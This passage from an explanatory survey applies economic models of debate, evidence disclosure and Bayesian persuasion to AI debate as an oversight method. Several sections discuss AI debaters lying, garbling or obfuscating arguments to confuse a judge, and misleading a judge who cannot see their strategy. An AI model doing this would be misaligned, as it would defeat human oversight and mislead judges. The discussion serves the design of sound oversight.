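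The remaining reason arises when debaters are unsure what evidence their opponent has. In D'Agostino and Seidmann's Example 5, knowing more about the other side's case hurts the defendant. Lawyers, however, have usually treated this uncertainty as a reason to speak second. D'Agostino and Seidmann quote the legal scholar Damaška, who thought any advantage of speaking first was small compared with the disadvantage of arguing before knowing how the other side's case will develop.

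In this example, a guilty defendant had both a motive and an opportunity, while an innocent defendant had only one of the two. One witness can prove motive and another can prove opportunity, so together they prove guilt. A guilty defendant can call both witnesses, but the prosecutor can call only one, and the defendant doesn't know which. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is above 0.6. The frequencies below are one choice that fits the example.

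| Cases in 100 | Truth | Defendant's witnesses | Prosecutor's witness | Verdict if prosecutor speaks first | Verdict if defendant speaks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Innocent | Opportunity | Opportunity | Acquit | Acquit |
| 5 | Innocent | Motive | Motive | Convict | Acquit |
| 30 | Guilty | Both | Opportunity | Acquit | Acquit |
| 20 | Guilty | Both | Motive | Convict | Convict |

Suppose the prosecutor speaks first and calls their only witness. The defendant always passes, since a guilty defendant who called the other witness would complete the proof of guilt. The judge hears only about opportunity in 75 cases and acquits, since only 30 of those defendants are guilty. The judge hears only about motive in 25 cases and convicts, since 20 of those defendants are guilty, so five innocent defendants are convicted.

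If the defendant speaks first, a guilty defendant must pick a witness without knowing which one the prosecutor has. The opportunity witness is the better choice, because in 30 of the 50 guilty cases the prosecutor has the same witness and can add nothing. In the other 20, the prosecutor adds the motive witness and wins. The judge now hears about motive alone only when the defendant is innocent, so the five innocent defendants go free and no other verdict changes.

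### Replies that hurt the second debater in other cases

A guilty defendant who speaks second and hears the motive witness will lose whatever they do, so calling the opportunity witness would not hurt them. If guilty defendants always called that witness, the judge would learn that motive alone is a sign of innocence. But a guilty defendant could then win an acquittal by keeping quiet. Before learning the facts of the case, a defendant would therefore like to commit to calling the opportunity witness if guilty. Without that commitment, an innocent defendant is convicted because a guilty one would be free to keep quiet.

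Speaking first can replace commitment because a guilty defendant then calls the opportunity witness before learning that silence would have been better. In D'Agostino and Seidmann's examples of the other two reasons, speaking second but committing in advance also leads to the same outcomes as speaking first. This isn't true in general, and in a further example one party would rather commit than speak first or second without committing.

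Debaters with different evidence don't always prefer to speak first. D'Agostino and Seidmann change each of the examples slightly and get a case where both debaters prefer to speak second. They also give an example where only the judge prefers one order, and another where neither order has an equilibrium that lets the judge tell every case apart. When the debaters share the same evidence, such an equilibrium always exists. So a rule about who speaks first that works for debaters with the same evidence may not work when their evidence differs.

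### Why two experts may investigate less than one

In the models so far, chance decides what each debater knows. In practice, finding evidence takes effort. In *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017), experts choose how much effort to put into gathering information before choosing what to reveal. Each expert puts in less effort when there is a second expert. As a result, a judge may do better with one biased expert than with two, even if the two have opposite biases.

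The phone, worth $200 with a good battery and $100 with a poor one, shows why. The seller would show a good battery report but hide a poor one. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller has a report half the time. With no rival, the buyer offers $133 if the seller stays silent, so showing a good report gains the seller $67. Now suppose there is also a rival who wants a low offer and has the report half the time. The rival would show only a poor report, so the rival's silence makes a good battery more likely. If both stay silent, the buyer offers $150, and showing a good report gains the seller only $50.

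To see what this does to the search for evidence, suppose that getting the report with probability x costs $26x², and that nobody else can see how hard a party has looked. Each party searches until a little more effort costs as much as it is expected to gain:

- With the seller alone, 50/(2 − x) = 52x, so x is about 0.80.
- With the seller and the rival, 25 = 52x for each of them, so x is about 0.48.

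In this example, adding an opponent more than doubles the buyer's error rate. A buyer who hears only the seller misjudges the battery when it is good and the seller has no report, which happens in about 10% of cases. A buyer who hears both the seller and the opponent gets no evidence in about 52% of cases and has to guess, and so is wrong in about 26% of all cases.

The same reasoning applies when evidence is only suggestive. An expert who reveals favourable evidence expects the judge's final belief to match the expert's own on average, whatever the other experts report. But when an expert says nothing, the judge suspects them of hiding bad news. If the available evidence was in fact favourable, this suspicion is mistaken, and the other experts' reports will tend to correct it. An expert therefore loses less by having nothing to reveal when there are other experts, but still gains as much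 by revealing good evidence. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves the underlying result, which is roughly that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to bring the other closer to their own view.

This works for allies as well as opponents, but it requires each expert's payoff to rise in proportion to the judge's belief. An AI debater rewarded with the judge's stated probability would meet this requirement, while one that gets a fixed reward for winning would not. The debaters also need to face some constraint on gathering information, such as a limit on how much they can search or reason before they speak.

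*Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) shows that punishing concealment can backfire. A party that had to reveal everything would have no reason to investigate, because its findings would leave the judge's belief unchanged on average. Penalties too mild to force full disclosure also reduce investigation. The judge then has less reason to suspect that silence hides bad news, so hiding it becomes more rewarding. When the cost of investigating rises with the square of effort, as in the phone example, a higher penalty for hiding evidence leads a single party to hide it at least as often and leaves the judge worse off.

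Xu and Suen also point out that Shin takes the parties' information as given when arguing for adversarial procedures, and that part of the advantage of these procedures comes from having two sources instead of one.

Even when the parties' information is fixed, an opponent can make a debater disclose less if showing evidence directly reduces the debater's payoff, as it might in an AI debate by using up part of a word limit. Kartik and colleagues find that in this case, the first debater discloses less when the second is better informed, because it expects the second's message to correct some of the judge's mistaken suspicion anyway. If hiding evidence directly reduces the payoff instead, the first debater discloses more. If neither does, the first debater discloses exactly what it would alone, although the second may adjust its disclosure to what the first has shown. These results assume that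 the debaters' evidence is independent given the truth, and that payoffs are again proportional to the judge's belief.

### When debaters can lie at a price

All these models assume that evidence can't be false. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021), the working-paper version of *Competition in Costly Talk*, drops this assumption. Two parties know the exact value of a number that measures how much better the first option is than the second. The judge wants the first option if the number is positive and the second if it is negative. Each party reports a number without seeing the other's report. A false report lowers that party's payoff, and the loss grows with the distance between the report and the truth.

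Lying occurs in every equilibrium. In some equilibria the judge still always makes the right choice, but Vaccari considers these implausible because they require the judge's beliefs to jump abruptly in response to small changes in the reports. In the equilibria Vaccari finds more reasonable, each party sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates, so for almost any true value, the judge has some chance of learning it exactly.

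The chance is higher when one option is much better. Suppose, as a simplified example, that winning is worth 4 to each party and that misreporting by a distance of d carries a penalty of d². If the parties are evenly matched, the judge follows whichever report is further from zero. If the truth is 3, the party that prefers the second option would have to report a number below −3. The penalty would be more than 36, which far exceeds the value of winning, so the party doesn't try. If the truth is 0.5, a report just below −0.5 carries a penalty of only slightly more than 1 and could win. The other party, whose option is in fact better, may then exaggerate in the opposite direction to avoid losing.

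When both reports favour the same option, the judge can infer the truth, since nobody would accept the penalty for lying and then concede anyway. When the reports conflict, the judge knows only that at least one party is lying and that the truth is somewhere between the two reports. Vaccari also shows that an inquisitorial procedure can beat an adversarial one when parties can lie, which confirms Shin's conjecture that the opposite result might depend on verifiable evidence.

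### What makes lying costly in an AI debate

Some debate experiments use software to check quotations against a source text. The judge can then see when a debater has made up a quotation, so a quotation's exact words come close to verifiable evidence. But the software doesn't check whether the debater interprets the passage correctly, leaves out relevant passages, or draws a conclusion that follows. It also can't help with questions that have no source text.

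An opponent can expose these other falsehoods if they notice them and can convince the judge. This is harder when debaters have different evidence, because an opponent who hasn't seen a document may not know that a claim about it is false. The penalty for lying also needn't grow with the size of the lie, although it does in Vaccari's model. A wild claim may be easy to refute, while a small error in a long argument can be hard to find and still change the answer.

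Another difference is that Vaccari's parties are penalized for lying whether they win or lose. If an AI debater's reward depends only on the verdict, a lie that the judge misses doesn't lower its reward. Lying also can't hurt a debater that is going to lose anyway, which could easily be true of one told to defend a false answer. A separate penalty for exposed lies would change this, and adding the same amount to the opponent's reward would keep the game zero-sum.

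Exposing a lie also requires a turn after it. If each debater speaks once, the second can expose the first debater's lies, but nobody can reply to the second. Giving the first debater another turn would solve this but leave that debater's closing statement unanswered. Checks that don't depend on the opponent are therefore most useful for testing the claims of whichever debater speaks last.

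## Debaters who fix their disclosure strategies in advance

In the models so far, a debater learns the facts of a case and then decides what to show. In information design, also known as Bayesian persuasion, a debater first commits to a rule that assigns a message to every possible state of the world. The actual state then determines which message the judge gets.

The seller of a used phone could commit in this way by booking a battery test and having the shop send the result straight to the buyer. The seller then can't hide a bad result, but can still choose a lenient test.

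The standard example is a prosecutor facing a judge, and Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, use numbers for it that would suit any debate. Debater A argues that a claim is true. The judge starts out believing it with probability 0.3, and rules for A if that belief reaches 0.5. With a perfectly accurate test, A wins 30% of the time. A does better with a test that passes every true claim and also passes three in seven of the false ones. The chance of a pass is then

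0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

and half of the claims that pass are true. A judge who sees a pass therefore believes the claim with probability 0.5, and A wins 60% of the time.

This judge knows exactly how lenient the test is, but the test doesn't make the judge more accurate. Without a test, the judge would reject every claim and be wrong about the 30% that are true. With the lenient test, the judge accepts every true claim but also accepts a false one in 30% of all cases, so the error rate is still 30%.

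A gets the extra wins by committing to a disclosure strategy in advance. If A instead learned whether the claim was true before deciding what to show, and could prove it if it was, unravelling would return A's win rate to 30%.

### Replies that add and replies that garble

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024), in *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, study debates in which a second debater, B, can respond. Both debaters choose their rules before anyone learns the state, and B sees A's rule before choosing. The audience knows both rules. In the original model, the audience is a population of citizens, each of whom supports A if their estimate of the state is above a personal threshold. A single judge with a threshold of 0.5 is a simpler version.

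There are two games, which differ in what B's reply can do. In the first, B can only add information, as when B answers one expert by calling another, and the audience can always work out from B's message what A showed. In the second, B can only garble what A showed, making it less informative, and the audience sees only the garbled version. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk give the examples of scandalous or entertaining remarks and contempt for the opponent, which make people doubt or ignore what the opponent has presented.

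Let F be the distribution of the true state, μ_A the distribution of the judge's estimates after A's message alone, and μ_B the distribution after B's reply. If "≽" means "at least as informative as", the two games are:

- Adding: F ≽ μ_B ≽ μ_A
- Garbling: μ_A ≽ μ_B

More information spreads out the judge's possible estimates without changing their average. For example, adding information can split an estimate of 0.5 into 0 and 1, each equally likely, and garbling that information can merge them back into 0.5.

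With one debater, the two games would be equivalent, since revealing part of a hidden state has the same result as blurring part of a revealed one. With two debaters, it's not obvious which game leaves the judge better informed, because A might reveal more if A expects B to blur some of it.

### Outcomes the second debater would leave alone

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk simplify both games with the idea of an unimprovable outcome. An outcome μ is a distribution of the judge's final estimates. It is unimprovable by disclosure for B if no additional information would raise B's expected payoff:

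V_B(μ) ≥ V_B(μ′) for every feasible μ′ ≽ μ.

It is unimprovable by garbling if the same inequality holds for every μ′ that is less informative than μ.

If B would change an outcome that A chose, A could have produced the changed version directly. So A can restrict its choice to outcomes that B would leave alone, and in equilibrium A picks its favourite among these. A has the same goal in both games but a different set of outcomes to choose from.

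In the example, suppose A's test leaves the judge with a belief μ of at least 0.5. B can then add a test that sometimes proves the claim and otherwise leaves the judge just below 0.5, which reduces A's chance of winning to about 2μ − 1. If A uses the lenient test, μ is 0.5 after a pass, so A almost never wins. If A's test leaves the judge at 0.8, A wins about 60% of those cases, although the claim is true in 80% of them. Because 2μ − 1 is less than μ whenever μ is below 1, A does worse by leaving any doubt. A therefore reveals everything and wins 30% of the time, and B has nothing to add.

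If B can garble A's evidence, B can do so thoroughly enough that the judge learns nothing. The judge's belief then stays at 0.3, and A always loses, however accurate A's test is.

| Who discloses | A's chance of winning | Judge's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 30% |
| A alone | 0.6 | 30% |
| A, then B can add | 0.3 | 0% |
| A, then B can garble | 0 | 30% |

When either debater can destroy the other's evidence, the judge's initial opinion determines the verdict. Garbling helps B here only because the judge initially favored B. If the starting belief were 0.7, A would win every garbled debate and the judge would again be wrong 30% of the time.

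### Why zero-sum debates go to extremes

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's Proposition 2 shows that, in the game in which B adds, full disclosure is an equilibrium outcome if it is Pareto undominated, meaning that no other outcome is better for one debater without being worse for the other. This condition always holds in a zero-sum debate, because one debater's gain is the other's loss. Either debater can also force full disclosure by revealing the state, so neither will accept less than full disclosure would give them, and therefore neither can get more.

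When B garbles, the same argument leads to no disclosure, because either debater can force that outcome. A can reveal nothing, and B can blur whatever A reveals. Theorem 1 combines the two results. With zero-sum payoffs, full disclosure is an equilibrium outcome when B adds information, and no disclosure is one when B garbles. This holds whatever the judge initially believed, and also if each debater's payoff rises in proportion to its share of the audience.

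The theorem needs further assumptions about the shape of the audience and the payoffs to exclude other equilibria. In the garbling example, A could sort claims into two groups, one with a 0.1 probability of being true and the other with a 0.4 probability. The judge would learn something but still reject every claim, so B would have no reason to interfere. Such equilibria give the debaters the same payoffs as silence.

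The order of speaking doesn't matter in either game. If B speaks first in the adding game and reveals nothing, A replies with the lenient test and wins 60% of the time. B does better by revealing everything, which limits A to 30%, the same as when A speaks first.

In D'Agostino and Seidmann's trial, by contrast, both sides could prefer to speak second, and an innocent defendant could lose because the judge suspected that witnesses were missing. If the defendant had committed in advance to calling every available witness, and the judge knew the commitment was binding, the judge would have no such suspicion and one witness would prove innocence. In the three-witness example, the defendant's chance of acquittal would rise from 0.6 in the bad equilibrium to 0.7.

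If payoffs aren't zero-sum, adding information may not lead to full disclosure, but it rarely leads to silence. By Proposition 2, apart from knife-edge preferences, silence is possible only if it is Pareto dominant, meaning that neither debater prefers any other outcome. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two attorneys argue over whether the CIA obtained a terrorist's confession legally or through torture, and both would rather not reveal information that helps terrorist groups train. They reveal everything if they care little about this, but if they care enough, neither wants to reveal anything.

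For garbling, the condition is reversed, and full disclosure is an equilibrium only if both debaters like it at least as much as anything else. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk also prove that garbling can't leave the audience better informed than adding, unless both debaters expect the same payoffs in the two games.

### Simultaneous disclosure and extra rounds

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, the debaters choose their disclosure strategies at the same time, and each can add to what the other reveals but not take it away. An outcome is an equilibrium if, whatever belief the judge ends up with, no debater could expect to gain by revealing more. There are usually many equilibria. Full disclosure is always one of them, even if both debaters would much prefer silence, because neither can undo the other's disclosure.

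In a zero-sum debate, full disclosure is the only equilibrium if the debaters' payoffs are sufficiently nonlinear in the judge's belief. A fixed prize for getting the judge's belief past 0.5 meets this condition. If payoffs are linear, every outcome is an equilibrium. This could matter for AI debate, where one natural reward is the probability the judge assigns to the debater's answer. In the example, the judge's belief averages 0.3 under any disclosure rule, so A expects a reward of 0.3 whether it reveals everything or nothing. This indifference applies when a debater chooses a single rule for both true and false claims. A debater who already knew the claim was true would still gain by proving it.

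The effect of competition also depends on which tests the debaters can run. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's model, each debater can choose any test, including one that duplicates the opponent's, and competition then never leads to a less informative outcome than collusion would. In a more general paper with the same title, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) find that competition can reduce the information revealed if the set of tests available to each debater is too limited.

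Equilibrium outcomes vary much less when debaters take turns. Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, study any number of debaters who speak in order. Each sees the earlier disclosure rules and can only add information. Except for knife-edge preferences, all equilibria give each verdict the same probability in each state. Any equilibrium has an equivalent in which only the first debater reveals anything, and reveals enough that no later debater wants to add more. Wu (2018), in *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, independently found this type of equilibrium and calls it silent. Wu solves the prosecutor example by working backwards from the judge, and gets payoffs of 0.3 and 0.7 whichever debater goes first. The published version, Wu (2023), proves that full disclosure is always an equilibrium for two debaters with zero-sum payoffs.

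Zero-sum payoffs are a special case, because a small change to one debater's payoff would make them no longer zero-sum. The general uniqueness result therefore doesn't automatically cover them. Li and Norman also give a condition that applies to any order of disclosure and to simultaneous disclosure. Full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, at each relevant belief short of certainty, at least one debater would rather reveal everything than leave the judge with that belief. In a zero-sum debate, this condition can fail only where both debaters are exactly indifferent between the two.

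Without zero-sum payoffs, the order can matter a lot. In one of Li and Norman's examples, two debaters have only partly opposed interests. Suppose the judge starts with a belief of 0.8:

- The first debater alone leaves the judge at either 0.5 or 1, so the judge becomes certain 60% of the time.
- With the other debater replying, the first leaves the judge at either 2/3 or 1, so the judge becomes certain only 40% of the time.
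- With the order reversed, the judge learns the truth every time.

Adding a debater at the end can therefore leave the judge less informed, but Li and Norman prove that adding one at the beginning can't, again apart from knife-edge cases. They find that a simultaneous equilibrium is never less informative than the sequential one if the debaters don't randomise over rules and can freely correlate their tests.

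Further rounds of rebuttal change almost nothing in this model. If five turns go to debaters 1, 2, 3, 3 and 2, the beliefs that nobody would want to refine are the same as if the turns went to 1, 3 and 2, because a debater can say at its last turn anything it could have said earlier. The one exception is that a debater may benefit from an extra turn at the start, because the opening speaker chooses among the possible outcomes.

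In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested part of this theory on people. A lone sender used a noisy test, as predicted, and the receiver followed the sender's suggestions. When two competing senders took turns, they revealed more in total than the lone sender.

### What a trained debater is committed to

Once training ends, an AI model's weights determine how likely it is to give each reply to each question, so it is committed to a strategy throughout a debate. In the economic models, the judge must also know that strategy, but a debate judge normally sees only the arguments.

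If the judge can't see the test, A has an incentive to change it. Suppose the judge in the example believes that A is using the lenient test, and so accepts every claim that passes. A can switch to a test that passes everything, and then A wins every time and the judge is wrong in 70% of cases. A judge who expected this would ignore the test. Without knowing the rule, the judge has to guess what a message or a silence means, as in the models where debaters choose after seeing the facts.

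The judge could try to learn the model's strategy from its record. That requires questions whose answers eventually become known, but debate is meant for questions whose answers people can't check. Researchers can run debates on questions with known answers, but this only helps if the model argues the same way when nobody knows the answer.

The judge may not need to know the whole strategy, though. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), the debaters choose their tests publicly but privately see the results, which they can then withhold or report truthfully. Under mild conditions on the judge's choices, the pure-strategy equilibria are the same as when the judge sees every result directly. If the judge knows that a debater ran a test, a missing result looks suspicious, so unravelling leads the debater to disclose it.

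Something similar might be possible for AI debaters with a log of each search and each piece of code the debater ran. The debater could still choose what to mention, but the judge would know what else it had looked at. The log wouldn't cover what the debater already knew from training or worked out without tools.

That prior knowledge also conflicts with the models' assumption that debaters know nothing about the state when they choose their rules. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk conjecture that their extreme results would survive if debaters did have private information, because in a zero-sum game the first debater can't gain by signalling what it knows. They also cite work showing that results of this kind tolerate small departures from full commitment. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model a sender who commissions a study and can influence the report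 with some probability. As that probability rises, the sender's payoff can drop suddenly, and the receiver can benefit. So partial commitment isn't necessarily bad for a judge, but its effects may be hard to predict from the case of full commitment.

### When an added argument confuses the judge

The argument for full disclosure depends on either debater being able to force it, but in a hard AI debate, perhaps neither can. A debater might present a complete and correct proof that the judge can't follow, and the judge's belief wouldn't change.

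Whether a reply adds to the opponent's evidence or garbles it also depends on the judge. A debate protocol can preserve the first debater's words, so that formally every reply only adds. That is enough for Gentzkow and Kamenica's judge, who processes everything without effort. They point out that this assumption prevents a debater from drowning out an opponent with useless messages. For a judge with limited time, a long and technical reply can have the same effect as deleting the opponent's evidence. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither the judge nor the opponent can easily locate, are particularly difficult.

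Suppose B's replies confuse the judge in half of all debates, regardless of who is right, and a confused judge falls back on the starting belief of 0.3. If A reveals everything, A wins 15% of the time instead of 30%, and the judge is wrong in 15% of cases.

A sophisticated judge might defend against this by considering which debater benefits from confusion. If B garbles only when A is right, confusion is evidence for A, and the judge should rule for A whenever B's reply makes the debate less clear. To keep winning by garbling, B would also have to garble more than three-sevenths of the debates it would have won with a clear reply, so that A is right in fewer than half of the confusing debates. A reward based on the verdict gives B no reason to avoid this, since B wins those debates either way. How the judge should interpret a reply therefore depends on what the debater does when its choice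 doesn't affect the verdict, as with the prosecutor who withholds conclusive evidence in D'Agostino and Seidmann's trial.

Judges may also react too weakly to evidence they understand. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) models a receiver who moves only part of the way from the old belief to the correct new one. In many settings, a sender gains by releasing information to this receiver in stages, which never helps when the receiver updates correctly. The number of messages could therefore affect the verdict, although it hardly matters in Li and Norman's model.

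Extra turns may also help an honest debater clear up confusion. Li and Norman think that explaining why courts and debates have several rounds of rebuttal requires looking at differences in what the parties know or limits on how much a single argument can convey. The case for rebuttals in AI debate therefore rests on problems that their model leaves out.

Banning garbling outright would be difficult. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk ask who would decide which arguments count as toxic in public life, and call the idea of regulating such arguments scary. They hope instead for competition between moderated platforms, where people speak one at a time and moderators can ban those who argue badly. An AI debate is easier to moderate because its designers set the rules and can limit the length of replies or penalise irrelevant ones. But a moderator who can't follow the argument may not be able to tell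 a reply that obscures the truth from one that explains a complicated truth, and a penalty for confusing the judge would then fall on both.

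## Rules for a judge who can hear only a few arguments

In Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's model, debaters end up revealing everything because either of them could do so alone. Neither can do this if the judge has time for only a few arguments. Some facts then stay hidden even if both debaters are willing to reveal them, so the rules of the debate have to help the judge learn as much as possible from the few facts presented.

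### Five reports and time for two

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a very small version of this problem. In one of their examples, two debaters argue before a judge about which of two TV channels is better. For each of the five weekdays, an expert report names the better channel. The judge wants the channel that is better on most days. Both debaters know all five reports, and the judge knows none. Each report can favor either channel, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible situations, which count equally.

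Debaters can show only reports that favour their own channel, and they can't forge them. If the judge had time for three reports, they could decide easily by asking one debater for three favourable reports and ruling for that debater if they produced them. But Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two reports in total. The judge announces in advance a rule for deciding the verdict from the reports shown, and the aim is to find the rule that gives the fewest wrong verdicts.

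| Format | Fewest wrong verdicts in 32 situations |
|---|---|
| One debater shows two reports | 4 |
| Both debaters show one report at the same time | 5 |
| One debater shows a report, then the other replies with one | 3 |

With one speaker, a judge who accepts any two favourable reports gives the wrong verdict in all ten situations where the speaker has exactly two. A better rule is to accept two reports only if both come from Monday to Wednesday or if they are Thursday's and Friday's. A speaker with three favourable reports always has such a pair, because at least two of the three days fall in the same group. A speaker with only two has such a pair in four of the ten situations.

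When both debaters choose at the same time, each has to guess what the other will show. Under the best rule, the verdict is equally likely to be right or wrong in ten situations, which counts as five errors.

Taking turns removes the guessing. This is one of the best rules for that format:

| If the first debater shows | The second debater wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
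| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose the first debater shows Monday's report. If Tuesday's report also favours the first debater, the second has no winning reply. The judge sees Monday's report and learns about Tuesday's from the second debater's failure to produce it.

The rule picks the wrong winner in three situations. The first debater wins when their channel is better only on Monday and Tuesday, or only on Wednesday and Thursday, and loses when it is better only on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

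Glazer and Rubinstein show that this rule is also an equilibrium strategy for a judge who hasn't committed to it. For example, if the second debater answers Monday with Wednesday, the judge infers that Tuesday favours the first debater. The probability that the first debater's channel is better is then 0.75. If the second debater answers with Tuesday, that probability is 0.2.

But there are other equilibria, including one that seems more natural. The first debater shows the earliest report in their favour, and the second replies with the next report in their own favour, if there is one. The judge assumes that any day a debater skipped favours the other side. This leads to seven wrong verdicts instead of three, so the judge still benefits from announcing the better rule, provided the debaters believe the announcement.

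### Why the force of a reply depends on what it answers

Under the best rule, the winner depends on which reports the debaters have and who speaks first, even though all five reports are equally informative. A judge who only counted reports would call every exchange of one report each a tie. If one debater has Monday and the other has Wednesday, the first speaker wins, because neither report answers the other. If they have Thursday and Friday, the second speaker wins. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every best rule includes at least one pair like Monday and Wednesday.

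People seem to have similar intuitions. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday's or Thursday's report, both of which favoured their side, would better answer Tuesday's. About 69% chose Wednesday's. In another question, students had to answer evidence that education had declined in Bangkok with evidence that it had improved in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of a different group of 62 students chose Brussels.

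This may look like a fallacy, since Manila is no better evidence about the world's capitals than Cairo is. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that people treat a distant reply as an admission that closer examples were no help. A debater who answers Tuesday with Thursday, for example, seems to concede Wednesday. The surveys are small, though, and they measured which reply students would choose, not whether it persuaded anyone.

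The best rule is also awkward to explain. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a simpler rule for the five cities, in which the second debater must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the region. This rule produces seven wrong verdicts, compared with only four when a single speaker must show two cities from the same group. Taking turns therefore helps only if the judge can use a good enough rule.

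### Letting debaters make claims or concessions

Glazer and Rubinstein eliminate the errors by letting debaters do more than show favourable reports. In one version, the first debater names three days that supposedly favour their channel, and the second wins only by showing that one of those days favours the other channel. The judge has to look at one report at most. This works like Lipman and Seppi's "believe unless refuted" rule, where an unsupported claim can be useful because the opponent could disprove it.

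In another version, debaters can also concede a day by showing a report that hurts their own case. The days form a circle, so Monday follows Friday. If the first debater shows a favourable report, the second must answer with one that favours their own side from one of the next two days. If the first debater concedes a day, the second must answer with a report that favours their own side from the day before or one of the two days after. If the first debater's channel is better on Monday, Wednesday and Thursday, the first debater can win by conceding Tuesday, because the second then needs a favourable report from Monday, Wednesday or Thursday and has none.

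This is a rare case where a debater benefits from being forthcoming. The debater wins by conceding because the judge decided in advance how to interpret a concession. If the judge treated it as just another point for the opponent, the debater would have no incentive to concede.

### When taking turns favours the simpler case

Taking turns can also help a debater who isn't right. *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* (Blanchenay, 2010) describes a model by Levy and Razin in which two debaters bid for two slots of a judge's attention. One debater's proposal takes one slot to explain and the other's takes two. If the debaters bid for both slots at once, the simpler proposal wins three times in four. If they bid for one slot at a time, the simpler proposal always wins, because the other debater gives up on a bidding war it can't profit from.

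Neither proposal is correct or incorrect in this model. Blanchenay concludes that when attention is scarce, taking turns tends to strengthen whatever advantage a side already has, whether from being right or from being easy to understand. The effect can reverse when the judge can hear more arguments. In AI debate, the true answer may often be the more complicated one, so taking turns could favor the false answer.

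### Whether to open with a weak argument

Debaters also have to decide when to use their stronger and weaker arguments. Chen and Olszewski (2014), in *Effective Persuasion*, find conditions under which the first debater should present weaker arguments before stronger ones. The second should match the strength of the argument it is answering. They find similar rules for choosing between evidence that is independent of the opponent's and evidence that may be correlated with it.

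The conditions concern how much each debater cares about changes in the audience's belief. Further gains above the starting belief must matter less and less, and so must further losses below it. Debaters must also be loss averse, meaning that a loss matters more to them than a gain of the same size. Suppose a debater values a ten-point shift in their favour at 10 and a ten-point shift against them at −20. A fifty-fifty gamble between the two is worth −5 on average, so the debater prefers an even exchange, which is worth 0. This preference may be part of the reason debaters match their opponent's strength.

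These conditions can't hold for both debaters in a zero-sum debate. If a ten-point move lowers one debater's reward by 20, it must raise the other's by 20. The other debater then values gains more than equal losses, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Chen and Olszewski's advice may therefore suit people who worry about embarrassment, but it doesn't apply directly to AI debaters with a zero-sum reward.

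### When a fixed number of facts is enough

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, extend the MNIST pixel game to a more general model called feature debate. A world w consists of a long list of features, and the question asks for the value of some function f(w) between 0 and 1. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Both debaters see every feature, and each states an answer, a₁ or a₂, at the same time.
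2. They take turns revealing one feature each, until each has revealed N. Chance decides who starts.
3. The judge works out f̂, the expected value of f given the revealed features.
4. Debater 1 gets |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and debater 2 gets the negative of that.

The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins. Kovařík and Carey leave out lying because an opponent could point out a falsely reported feature and the judge could check it. Their judge updates correctly on each feature but doesn't consider why a debater chose to reveal it.

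If f depends on at most N features, the debate gives the correct result, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible.

For example, suppose a machine is safe only if three components all work, and each works with probability 0.1. In fact, all three work, so the correct answer is 1. If each debater can reveal only two features, a debater arguing for the correct answer can show that two components work. The opponent then reveals something irrelevant, and the judge puts the probability that the machine is safe at 0.1. Both debaters can predict this, so both do best by answering 0.1, an error of 0.9. If each could reveal three features, both would answer 1.

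In this example, the true answer takes longer to prove. Kovařík and Carey also describe questions where the judge's opinion stays unstable. Suppose the question is whether the number of faulty components is odd. If each component is equally likely to be faulty or not, the judge stays at 50% until the last one is revealed. If faults are rare but every component happens to be faulty, each revelation makes the judge nearly certain of the opposite answer, so the last speaker has a large advantage.

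A debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem, which forces the opponent to use a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. If each problem takes three turns to explain away, two such problems can use up six of the opponent's turns.

Swapping the speaking order can reveal some of these failures. In feature debate, speaking second never gives a debater a worse final estimate than speaking first. If the two orders lead to estimates of 0.2 and 0.8, every answer between them is optimal, and at least one of those answers is wrong by 0.3 or more. But the estimate can be wrong even when the two orders agree, as in the example of the three working components, where both orders give 0.1.

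Debates can get close to the truth sooner if no single detail matters too much. Kovařík and Carey consider arguments that reveal only one binary digit of a feature at a time, much as a judge might learn which city someone lives in but not their address. Suppose that changing feature i can change the answer by at most L/2ⁱ. Their proof shows that after N = 1 + 2 + … + n turns each, the error is at most

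L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹.

If L is 1, this bound is about 0.19 after 10 turns each and 0.01 after 45. Kovařík and Carey simplify it to L/2^⌊√N⌋, but that gives 0.125 for 10 turns, which is smaller than their proof supports.

They expect debate to work better when debaters can make broader claims than "this feature has this value". For example, one debater may say that a brown patch in a photo is a dog's ear, and the other that it is a cat's collar. The debaters can then narrow the disagreement until the judge can settle it by checking one pixel. Several formal AI debate protocols similarly have the judge check a single disputed step.

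### When each side shows only its best evidence

Many questions come down to weighing separate pieces of evidence for and against an answer. If the pieces are independent given the truth, each one multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, or equivalently adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Kovařík and Carey find that each debater then shows its N strongest pieces, whatever the opponent does and whoever speaks first. The judge ends up at

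final log-odds = starting log-odds + N strongest pieces for − N strongest pieces against.

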